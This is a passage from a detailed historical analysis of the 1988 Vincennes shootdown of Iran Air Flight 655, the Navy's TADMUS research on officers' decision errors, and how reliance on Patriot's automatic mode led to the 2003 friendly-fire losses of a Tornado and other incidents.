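Fogarty's main explanation was stress. On the advice of Navy medical officers, he wrote that the petty officer seemed to have become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and then unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack, which the report gives the medical term "scenario fulfillment". The petty officer reported the aircraft's distance and altitude in every gap in the voice traffic because he feared that the officers would forget about it during the gunfight. By the end, according to Crist, he was reportedly yelling.

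Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the petty officer may have read out the distance and his listeners took it for the altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself. The distance was falling from 15 to 10 miles in those seconds, while the altitude was between 11,000 and 13,000 feet. Someone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could easily have understood thousands of feet. By the petty officer's own recollection, the aircraft was at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

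Some of the memories probably formed after the shot. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles. Fogarty matched this to the altitude of the Airbus's falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

Captain Rogers did not accept that his crew had panicked. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) reports that a Navy medical team that visited the ship gave Rogers a draft finding that seems to support him. The team thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would share the same distortion. Five psychologists who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association took the opposite view, but they worked from the investigation report and its endorsements.

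Rogers blamed a mix-up of track numbers, and Dotterway's thesis supports him. The Vincennes first shared its track of the airliner with other ships under the number 4474. The Sides was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and the Vincennes's system adopted that number. The number 4474 was soon reassigned to an American Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, which was descending toward its carrier. Cox writes that Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

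Some figures in the U.S. Department of Defense volume fit this account. The ship's first written report gave the target's speed as 445 knots, close to the Navy jet's 448 and well above the Airbus's speed of about 385. The sailor who remembered 12,000 feet at 25 miles was off by 3,600 feet for the airliner, but the Navy jet was at 11,900 feet at about that time.

The swap still cannot explain everything. The tapes show that one operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The number disappeared from the system 40 seconds later, before the petty officer's main reports of a descent. Fogarty concluded that no track-number problem had occurred, but he had checked whether 4131 ever referred to two aircraft, and the dispute is about 4474. The tapes did not record what Rogers and the officers beside him called up on their consoles, so nobody can now establish whether one of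 them asked for 4474. Dotterway relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious stake in the answer. Roberts, who supervised her thesis, doubts that anyone will settle the matter, and *The Vicennes incident*, a later article, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation.

### What the screens left out

The crew's equipment made either kind of mistake harder to catch. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, each 42 inches square. These showed each track's position, course and speed and could carry a short written label, but they could not show altitude as it changed. Altitude appeared as a number on a small console display, so to find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read the number, remember it and read it again a few seconds later. Few people will do that during a gunfight, while trying to tell two aircraft apart,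 unless they already have a doubt.

The screen in front of Rogers's air defense adviser showed the airway to Dubai as a single line. The real airway was 20 miles wide, and Flight 655 was inside it, a little over three miles from the center. Rogers took that distance as a sign that the aircraft might not be an airliner, because the airliners he had watched had kept close to the centerline.

Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and that it put the vital information where a captain could see it without looking back and forth. He and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room, and it seemed hard even to them to separate the crucial information from the rest.

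Rogers had also rearranged the crew members whose job was to check one another. He wanted his best air defense officer beside him as his adviser, so he moved him out of the post normally responsible for the ship's air defense. A less experienced officer, who had qualified for that post only through on-the-job training, took over. The adviser also had to handle the radio link with Less's staff. Crist thought this removed a double check on the reports. A glance at the console in front of the adviser would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. He did not check, explaining that he had worked with the men making the reports and "had no reason to doubt them".

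### A person approved the shot

The Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 with human approval. Captain Rogers authorized the engagement after requesting and receiving his superior's agreement, and the Aegis setting that fires without human approval played no part. Under the ship's standing orders, only Rogers and the tactical action officer could release weapons. The officer running air defense had to complete a sequence of buttons before a missile could launch, and in the last minute he repeatedly got it wrong. He pressed "engage" and "assign" several times, and each time the console displayed a message to select a weapon first. The ship's one working close-in gun could fire by itself and was in automatic mode, but a "hold fire" order was on. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would have changed nothing, because the ship already worked that way.

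Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data were accurate. The computer had the right altitude and the right civil code, but crew members mistakenly identified the aircraft as an F-14 and reported that it was descending. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the information from his computer system, he might not have fired. Crowe added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of an aircraft, which was still a matter for human judgment. These findings suggest almost the opposite of the popular account, given by Singer among others, in which the crew trusted the computer over their own judgment.

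Singer's reading is partly right. Once a sailor had entered the F-14 label, it appeared on the large screen next to correct radar information, and Crist thought that entering it had turned it into "a positive, authoritative identification". The officers may have trusted it more because it was on the display. But the crew was not going along with a computer that had misidentified the aircraft, and better recognition software would not have fixed the panel that was picking up signals from the wrong place.

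The clearest case of deference to Aegis that morning happened on another ship, the Sides, which also had the aircraft on radar. Cox writes that its captain, Commander David Carlson, decided the aircraft was an airliner but did not say so over the radio because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its far better radar, had a better picture than he did.

### "Unknown assumed enemy"

Crowe argued that mistaking the airliner for an F-14 made little difference. Without the mistake, he wrote, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have been obliged to treat it the same way. He repeated the claim to reporters in August 1988. If he was right, the stray IFF reply did not change the outcome, and the ship fired because of what the aircraft did and how the ship had to label it.

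Much of the evidence supports his view. The problems he listed as beyond Rogers's control were the gunfight, the aircraft's takeoff from a military airfield, its course straight at the ship, the absence of telltale radar signals, the unanswered warnings and the lack of time. None of these depended on the F-14 label. He also discounted the facts that suggested an airliner. An attacker could send a civil code, and Iranian fighters had sent no code at all when they threatened American ships in April. An attacker might fly in an airway, since airways covered more than half of the Gulf. An aircraft at 13,000 feet could still dive and attack within the last nine miles.

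Crowe's claim goes further than the evidence. The label "unknown assumed enemy" applied to every aircraft that came out of Iran, including airliners. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, only two of them to commercial aircraft. Crews were therefore letting airliners through day after day, usually without calling them, even though those from Iran carried the hostile label. In practice, crews did not treat an "assumed enemy" like an F-14. The gunfight made 3 July different and might have been enough on its own to bring about the shot, but Crowe did not show that it would have been.

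The air defense adviser told Less that the aircraft was an F-14, and Less gave this as one of his reasons for agreeing to the engagement. He might also have agreed to fire on an unidentified aircraft, but he would have had a reason to ask more questions. If Fogarty was right about the petty officer, the F-14 label also caused the false reports of a descent, because it led the petty officer to expect an attack and to read the data to fit one. Crist thought that the last of those reports may have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted that one piece of information had settled the matter, and noted that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the order to fire. He also recommended a display that would have exposed the error.

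Identifying the aircraft from the odds alone would have been hard in any case. The Bandar Abbas schedule for that Sunday listed ten flights, but these were apparently only six takeoffs, because several destinations shared a flight number and a departure time. F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the same airport over the previous eight days. On those numbers, a departing aircraft was much more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. But on three of the last four days the F-14 patrol had started at 07:00, and this aircraft took off at 06:47. With one airliner overdue and a fighter patrol possibly about to begin, the crew could reasonably have thought the chances about even, and a default label of "enemy" made the aircraft seem more likely than that to be hostile.

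A default assumption matters most when there is no time to disprove it. According to Crowe, Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came." Only a few things could have supplied it. A fighter could have gone to look, but none was near enough. The aircraft could have turned away, but its pilot had no reason to. Flying very high could also have helped, since Fogarty thought crews would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but air traffic control had assigned this short flight only 14,000 feet.

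That left an answer over the radio, and the warnings were poorly suited to getting one. The ship made some of its calls on the military frequency, which airliners would not answer, according to the Navy's briefing. On the civil frequency it addressed an unidentified aircraft by course, speed and position, so a busy pilot could not easily tell that the call was for him. Fogarty thought the pilot probably was not listening to the civil frequency during the climb, when he had to talk to air traffic control. Each ship had one civil-type radio, and changing its preset channels could take an hour, so the ships could not simply switch to the controllers' frequency. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June a British Airways flight near Dubai had turned on an American ship's instructions and almost hit another airliner.

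If the crew had assumed that an unidentified aircraft was civilian until it proved hostile, they would have held fire when Flight 655 did not answer the radio, and the airliner would have been saved. The same assumption would have let a real F-14 come within range, and sailors on the Stark had died after their ship held its fire too long. The assumption therefore has to depend on which aircraft usually fly in the area, but the directive in force treated an airport with daily passenger flights as if only enemies used it. Crist ordered the directive corrected. Fogarty also suggested that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, which would have made the airlines partly responsible for showing that their aircraft were civilian.

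### What the Sides made of the same aircraft

The crew of the Sides watched the same airspace with a less capable radar. Their judgment was easier because the aircraft was passing them rather than coming straight at them, and they were not fighting gunboats. They recorded the civil code and the climb correctly. One crew member concluded that the aircraft was a regular Iranian passenger service, which American sailors called a "Haj" flight. He and another man thought the officer in charge of the watch had been told this, but the officer did not remember hearing it. Another man on board recalled that, in the last minute before the missiles hit, people were shouting that it was a commercial aircraft.

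An officer of the Sides, whose name the Pentagon blacked out, testified that he had judged the aircraft no threat to his ship and then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He cited the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and what had happened with earlier flights. His testimony does not imply that he doubted the aircraft was an F-14, whereas in Cox's later account Carlson concludes that it is an airliner. Cox's version may include some hindsight. In both accounts, the officers on the Sides had heard the Vincennes identify an F-14 and still saw no need to shoot.

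The crews of both ships also tried the same test and drew opposite conclusions. Carlson had his fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft, because a military pilot would get a warning in the cockpit and probably react. Airliners do not normally carry the equipment that gives this warning. The aircraft did nothing, and Carlson took this as a sign that it was civilian. Rogers ordered the same thing on the Vincennes, and the air defense adviser thought the aircraft then turned toward the Elmer Montgomery. The ship's tapes show that at 06:53 the crew had still not completed the button sequence needed to point the radar, so the aircraft probably had nothing to react to.

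### The argument over blame

Fogarty, Crist and Crowe all concluded that Rogers had acted properly given what he knew. Crowe wrote that a captain in combat cannot clear up every ambiguity before he acts, and that Rogers had to rely on his team. He held Iran mainly responsible, because Iranian boats had started the fight and Iran had let an airliner take off into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported in August 1988 that no one would face discipline and that Carlucci had withdrawn a letter of censure to one officer. Carlucci told reporters he found a "sense of inexorability" in the evidence. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

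The critics looked at how the captain came to be in that position. Carlson was the best-known critic inside the Navy. Outside it, *Newsweek* published "Sea of Lies", an investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles, in July 1992. According to Roberts's summary, "Sea of Lies" described "a naval fiasco" with an overeager captain and panicked sailors, and accused the Navy of covering it up. Cox reports that other officers also thought Rogers's aggressiveness had caused his predicament. The Vincennes was already nicknamed "robo-cruiser", partly for its technology and partly for the way Rogers handled the ship.

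The charge of concealment has some support. Crowe told a press conference soon after the shootdown that the Vincennes had been in international waters, and he later admitted publicly that this was wrong. The secret version of Fogarty's report recorded that the ship had entered Iranian waters, but the public version left this out. Fogarty also found no fault with the fight against the gunboats, although it took most of Rogers's attention.

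The critics' strongest argument concerns the ship's position and the time it left for a decision. At six miles a minute, every ten miles between the ship and the airport added 100 seconds to the flight. If the Vincennes had stayed on its original station, 50 miles away, Flight 655 would have needed more than eight extra minutes to reach it, and might never have flown toward it. Without a gunfight, Rogers would also have been free to look at the screen himself. But a helicopter crew had reported to Rogers that they were under fire, and boats had turned toward his ships. A captain who ignored both could also have lost people.

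When Rogers turned the key, the Vincennes was about one mile from the center of a published airway. Any airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai would have taken off from an airfield that the military also used and flown almost straight at the ship at a moderate altitude and a steady speed. Its pilot would probably have been talking to air traffic control instead of listening to the distress frequency. Crowe counted the course, the airfield and the pilot's silence among the reasons Rogers could not rule out an attack. All three would have fit either an F-14 on an attack run or the passenger flight that used that route twice a week.

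## 1988 to 2002: what the Navy learned and how Patriot came to fire automatically

The Navy and the Army drew opposite lessons about automation from fighting in the Gulf. People on the Vincennes had approved the wrong shot, so the Navy paid for research into how officers judge a doubtful aircraft. The Army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, took the result for a success and began to rely on the mode.

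### Why experienced officers misjudge aircraft

The Navy called its research program Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces it to the opposite errors of the Stark and the Vincennes. The researchers studied how officers identify aircraft, especially close to land, where harmless and hostile aircraft fly near each other.

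An officer with complete information would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and infer what it intends, and two or three of them are rarely enough. Altitude, for example, is often inconclusive. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000 feet. Many aircraft fly in between, as Flight 655 did. A pilot flying low may slow down to aim better at the ship, or for some other reason. An officer learns more from how these values change than from a single reading, but someone has to remember the earlier values, often for several aircraft at once.

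When an aircraft is minutes away, experienced people recognize the situation as a kind they know and do what usually works. They don't have time to list the options, score each one and choose the best, as textbook decision theory recommends. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis of how captains and tactical action officers work together. In 87% of the exchanges they used to assess a situation, they matched what they saw to something familiar, and in 12% they built a new story to explain the evidence. When they chose what to do, they recognized a tactic that fit the rules of engagement 94% of the time. Recognition makes experts fast, but if they misread the situation at the start, they are likely to choose the wrong response too.

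TADMUS researchers then put experienced officers through simulated missions with ordinary Navy equipment. The officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and they attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some held on to their first judgment of a track whatever they learned later.

The list closely resembles the explanations for the Vincennes shootdown, partly because the researchers knew the case and had reason to look for such errors. Their results therefore cannot establish what happened on the ship, but they show that competent officers make these mistakes even in a laboratory, where they are in no danger. Captain Rogers had denied that his crew panicked, and the tests suggest that a crew can misremember an aircraft's altitude without panicking.

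### A display that leaves the judgment to people

The researchers designed a new display that changed how a ship's captain and tactical action officer saw data the ship already had. They decided that the computer should not filter the data or process it heavily, and should leave as much of the decision as possible to people.

| Part of the display | What the officers see | Mistake it is meant to prevent |
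|---|---|---|
| Track profile | The aircraft's altitude and distance over time, replayed whenever an officer selects it | Remembering a climb as a descent |
| Track summary | Current data, with an arrow for rising, level or falling | Having to compare successive altitude readings |
| Priority buttons | The most urgent tracks in a row that reorders itself | Fixing on one aircraft and forgetting the rest |
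| Response manager | A timeline of planned actions and the ones already taken | Forgetting a step, such as a warning |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the current judgment, and the assumptions behind it | Clinging to a first impression |

The arrow gives officers the cue that Crowe had asked for after the Vincennes shootdown.

The basis for assessment is the most ambitious part. For example, an officer may have to assume that a track is carrying a weapon to call it a threat. Seeing that assumption on the screen may make the officer think of sending a friendly aircraft to look. Morrison and colleagues expected this part to be especially useful for avoiding shots at friendly and neutral aircraft. On the Vincennes, a similar list could have shown the civil code and the climb beside the report of an F-14.

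However, the list showed the evidence behind the computer's own threat assessment, so a hurried officer could still rely on the assessment without reading the list. The design made the assessment easier to check but could not ensure that officers checked it.

### Eight teams in a simulator

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight teams of expert Navy decision makers, focusing on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Each team played four scenarios in a simulated combat information center, two with the usual displays alone and two with the new display added, for a total of 16 runs in each condition. The researchers trained every team on both sets of equipment beforehand and varied the order between teams so that practice would not favor either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many tracks in a short time, many of them highly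 ambiguous.

When the officers had the new display, observers who checked once a minute found them attending to it 66% of the time. With the display, the teams spoke significantly less to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats.

Less talk to clarify the situation would have helped on the Vincennes, where false reports of a descent spread over the voice circuit. Early identification helps prevent both false engagements and missed attacks. Extra defensive actions mainly help a crew that, like the Stark's, is about to miss a real attack. Morrison and colleagues do not highlight a reduction in false engagements, the kind of error that had killed 290 people.

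An experiment of this size could hardly have detected a drop in mistaken shots. If teams with ordinary equipment wrongly fired in one run out of ten, sixteen runs would produce one or two such shots. A display that halved the rate would prevent about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who designed the display also ran the test, the officers knew when they were using it, and the researchers could not work out which parts had helped. They did drop one part, a set of colored squares that showed how well a track fitted the profile of a known threat, because the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended.

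In 1996 the display was still a laboratory prototype, and the researchers were testing a revised version. Schmorrow evaluated the usability of a Navy decision support system for the combat information center in a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The program spent its last years testing displays and team training together. It is unclear how much of the display reached ships, so TADMUS gives better evidence about the mistakes officers make than about how well the Navy reduced them.

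### Patriot's automatic mode in 1991

In 1991 the Army had to defend against the Scud, a crude tactical ballistic missile that Iraq fired at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Such a missile burns its fuel early in flight and then falls on its target at great speed.

A Scud flies for minutes, but a battery's own radar detects it only near the end of its flight. In an illustrative case that describes no real battery, the radar detects the missile at 80 km, the planned intercept is at 15 km, the missile falls at 1,800 m/s and the interceptor averages 1,200 m/s. The missile covers the 65 km between detection and intercept in about 36 seconds, and the interceptor takes 12.5 seconds to get there. If classification takes ten seconds and launch takes five, the crew has under nine seconds to decide.

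Nine seconds is enough time for an operator to press a button, but not to ask anyone whether the track makes sense. According to Hawley, the computer also gave crews too little help in semi-automatic mode for such an engagement. Crews therefore switched to automatic, despite the 1984 guidance. Hawley considers the first Scud engagement in that mode the start of an era in which Patriot crews left decisions to the machine.

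Crews usually have minutes to assess the kind of ambiguous aircraft that TADMUS studied. A falling Scud allowed much less time, so requiring a person to approve the shot would have added a step but little judgment.

However, Patriot crews in 1991 operated alongside a large friendly air force. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls, in which automatic mode nearly led to shots at friendly aircraft because the system had misclassified or misidentified them. He does not say how many there were or which aircraft were involved. Such reports can be a warning, but because none of these close calls ended in a shootdown, it was also easy to take them as a sign that the arrangement was safe.

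### How many Scuds Patriot hit

Claims about Patriot's success shrank after the war. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged. The Army later claimed that Patriot had succeeded against about 80% of the missiles it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 50% over Israel, and in 1992 lowered these figures to about 70% and 40%. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had studied news video of the engagements, told a House committee in April 1992 that the true rate might be far below 10%, possibly zero. Later that year the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress, found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements.

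Part of the disagreement was over what counted as a success. Iraq's modified Scuds often broke up as they fell, so an interceptor could hit a piece of the missile, or explode close to it, while the warhead went on to the ground. Postol's method also had a weakness, because ordinary television cameras take too few frames per second to show exactly where a fast interceptor exploded. The auditors' 9% was the share of engagements with good proof of success, not an estimate of the hit rate, and the Army had not collected the data to settle the rest. The evidence rules out the early claims of near-perfect success but does not yield a reliable hit rate.

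The favorable account of Patriot's performance persisted, even among critics of how the Army used the system. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco wrote in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that Patriot's success against Iraqi missiles had "dramatically demonstrated" the value of automating engagements. Hawley was later more guarded, and in 2017 he declined to take a side.

The main danger to friendly pilots was that Patriot's software could misclassify their aircraft as a missile, an error that could kill them in automatic mode. The argument over the hit rate did not address this danger. Destroying every Scud would have shown that Patriot could stop missiles, but not how often it misclassified aircraft.

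### Automatic fire in shared airspace

Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself regarding Patriot and its capabilities", and that this pride led to complacency and then to reliance on automatic mode. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) also describes a slower process. After 1991 the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles, and each upgrade added automation to cope with harder threats. The crew's job gradually shifted from operating the system to supervising it, but training and procedures did not change to match.

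He quotes that culture's slogan as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The wording appears to come from the Army's classified inquiries into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which would make it more than one critic's impression.

A crew can let the computer engage ballistic missiles automatically without endangering aircraft, as long as the software never confuses the two. The crews believed that it never did, and according to Hawley nobody corrected them. When the enemy fires no missiles, every track labeled as a ballistic missile is a mistake. If a battery stays in automatic mode for weeks without enemy launches while friendly aircraft fly overhead, the software has many chances to make that mistake.

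### Hawley's 1992 warning

In 1992 Hawley was working on automation in air defense at Fort Bliss in Texas, then the home of the Army's air defense school. After reading the research on people and automated systems, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but "got nowhere". He made his case in a paper that the Army did not publish at the time.

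The 2005 report by Hawley and colleagues is the published version, but it cannot be the original text because it cites work from after 1992. Much of the research behind it was already available by 1992. A 1982 book on vigilance reported that even motivated people struggle to keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that operators who no longer control a process directly are slower to notice problems and to take over, and that automation often increases the need for training. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1987 that operators of automated systems might be "riding on the skills" they had learned on manual ones, and that their successors would not have those skills.

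However, Hawley and colleagues draw their explanations of automation bias and over-reliance on automation from papers published in 1996 and 1997. The 1992 paper may have described the same tendencies, but it predates those studies.

*Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) is better evidence of what Hawley thought at the time. It covers contract work for the Army from October 1992 to September 1993. Hawley warned that operators of automated systems lose track of the situation and let their skills decay. He also warned about semi-automatic mode, in which a Patriot operator had to make keyboard entries and work switches by hand to stay in the loop. He thought the machine could do these things better, and that an operator who did them mechanically after each machine decision controlled very little. He compared this to filling in a log without attending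 to what one writes. If he was right, switching a battery from automatic to semi-automatic mode would have given the crew a veto but not made them likely to use it well.

He proposed letting operators divide the rules between themselves and the computer, and change the division during a battle. They could have chosen any level between semi-automatic and automatic, and set different levels for different groups of tracks, much as an Aegis captain can. He did not claim that this would work. He cited a warning about mode confusion, in which people lose track of which mode a flexible system is in. He also cited a simulated air defense task in which a computer aid helped operators with the most urgent tracks but made them worse at less urgent, still important ones. His team was building a simulator to test such arrangements, but the contract ended for lack of money before they could run the experiments.

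The 1994 report contains no warning that Patriot might shoot down friendly aircraft. The evidence that the 1992 paper predicted this is an anecdote from Hawley, who recalls a senior warrant officer who had helped to investigate the 2003 shootdowns telling him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". Hawley's memory may be imperfect on details. He dates the end of his project to late 1992, but according to the 1994 report he was doing similar work for the Army well into 1993, though he may mean a different project. He also says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error an automated system will produce, but not how many or when. The claim about the 1992 paper is credible if it means only that the paper predicted the kinds of error. The Army had also published a related warning in 1994 and cleared it for public release.

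### Less training and less experience

According to Hawley, the Army lowered the experience level of Patriot crews after the 1991 war and reduced operator and crew training. He gives no figures, so the size of the cuts is unknown. He attributes them to a common belief that a more automated system needs less skilled operators.

There was some basis for this belief. In 1994 Hawley himself had raised the possibility that a good computer aid would let operators perform well with much less training. He asked how much the Army was willing to pay for skilled people at the lower levels, who would seldom need their skills. But he said harder decisions would then have to go to a higher command post with better trained people. The Army's assignment practices put inexperienced people both in the van from which a battery fires and in the battalion post above it, so a lieutenant unsure about a track could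 call the battalion and reach someone who knew little more.

In Hawley's view, the training that remained taught the wrong things. Units practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up equipment, as a sequence of steps. Examiners passed crews on routine drills, and the crews took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army's later inquiry also criticized the emphasis on "rote drills". Drills can teach an operator to respond to a missile label within seconds, but they give no practice in noticing that the label is wrong, which was the crew's only job in automatic mode.

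### What the tests found

The Army had evidence before 2003 that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley reports that this showed up in a series of operational tests, in which soldiers try out a system under realistic conditions. Software upgrades only partly fixed the problem, and the findings did not make it into operator training or unit procedures. Developers looked for better technology, including artificial intelligence and ways to recognize an aircraft without a reply from it. These might eventually have reduced the errors, but in the meantime crews were still trusting a system with a known fault.

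The Army also had a program, MANPRINT, that was supposed to make sure its equipment suited the soldiers who used it. In 2007 Hawley reviewed MANPRINT's assessments of Patriot from the mid-1980s onward because an officer had asked how 20 years of such work had missed the problem. The assessors had studied controls, displays and symbols, relying heavily on questionnaires and interviews, and they kept doing so as the operators' job changed. When people performed badly in a test, officials tended to call it a training issue to fix later, and mostly never fixed it. Hawley blames his own profession for this, along with the contractor, the developers and the testers, so the criticism is less self-serving than his story of the ignored warning.

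He found no reference in those documents to the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed it widely and the Navy had started a research program because of it. Both services depended on people to notice a wrong label in time, though the lesson would not have applied directly to Patriot, since the Vincennes crew had approved their shot and Patriot crews were approving fewer of theirs. The Navy had put experienced officers in a simulator and recorded how they missed wrong labels. The Army's testers assumed that Patriot operators would make up for the known errors in classifying tracks, and according to Hawley they never tested whether the operators could.

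## 2003: Patriot shoots down two friendly aircraft

Within two weeks of the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American Patriot batteries had shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. In both cases the computer had labeled the aircraft a missile. The Army had seen this kind of error before the war, in exercises as well as operational tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice during a joint exercise in March 2000 and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in another exercise in April 2002.

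Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop tactical ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. A crew that would never have fired at a track labeled "aircraft" could still kill a pilot by accepting a label that misidentified the plane as a missile.

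### A Tornado on its way home

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

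The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their battery had shot down a real Iraqi missile the day before, which probably made the next warning easier to believe.

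Patriot recognizes a hostile missile partly by how it flies and partly by its failure to answer an IFF query. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet descending toward an air base could meet them. The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would have raised the risk of missing an unexpected missile, but with thousands of friendly flights overhead that risk would have been worth accepting.

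The RAF board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during its mission. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF mode, Mode 4, before engine start, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. The board thought the most likely explanation was a failed power supply, which might not have triggered any warning in the cockpit. Without knowing about the failure, the crew could not follow the procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed. Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had traveled with a Patriot battalion, recalls in the investigation *Blue On Blue* that soldiers first heard that the dead airmen were at fault. The RAF board concluded that the navigator had not switched the system off, either deliberately or by accident.

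Two other sources of information were missing. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but if the power failure had disabled every mode, the codes would have made no difference. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link and reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, points out that the battery was relying only on Mode 4 for identification, and Mode 4 failed.

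### What a delay would have done

The RAF board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado. The computer kept updating its classification based on the aircraft's flight path, which somewhat resembled a missile's while the Tornado descended toward the battery. Waiting would have helped to tell the two apart, even if the crew had done nothing else, because a pilot who is about to land has to level off and turn toward the runway, while an anti-radiation missile has to keep heading for the radar.

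Captain Rogers gained little by holding his fire aboard the Vincennes, but if the Patriot crew had waited, a corrected label would probably have appeared on the screen they were already watching.

The Patriot crew may also have had time to wait. If the Tornado was 25 km away when they fired, as FlightGlobal reports, and flying at an assumed 250 m/s, it was 100 seconds from the battery. Thirty seconds later it would have been 17.5 km away, and an interceptor averaging 900 m/s could still have hit it about 14 km out. A real missile on the same track and at the same speed would have left them as much time, unless it accelerated.

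Hawley gives a much shorter decision time for this engagement, less than ten seconds. A crew could radio the neighboring battery in one minute but not in ten seconds. The RAF figure is probably better, because the board had the witness statements. Hawley mentions the Tornado only in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, although the computer had labeled it an anti-radiation missile. His figure may cover only the last part of the decision.

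The Army had trained the crew to trust the system and not to wait, a practice that had grown after the 1991 war. The RAF board described the operators as fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats, not how to spot a false alarm.

### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

A few days into the war, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system. The pilot fired a high-speed anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar dish but injured no one. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), which quotes a Washington Post report, places the incident a day after the loss of the Tornado, while FlightGlobal dates it to 25 March.

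Coalition aircrews had become afraid of Patriot. The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* quotes Lambeth, who reports that several pilots had to maneuver hard, release decoys and call the radar planes to get a Patriot battery to break its lock. This fear made the airspace more dangerous for both aircrews and Patriot crews, since a frightened pilot may shoot at a friendly battery, and a crew that has just lost a radar has more reason to believe it faces anti-radiation missiles.

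The incident also suggests what the crew that shot down the Tornado risked by waiting. A real anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot battery, and the Army lost a radar but no soldiers. Losing a radar is serious because nearby troops lose their protection against ballistic missiles, and another missile might have landed closer to the crew. Even so, holding fire for another 20 or 30 seconds would have risked equipment more than the operators' lives.

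### The standby order and the F/A-18

According to Hawley, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at a track before firing.

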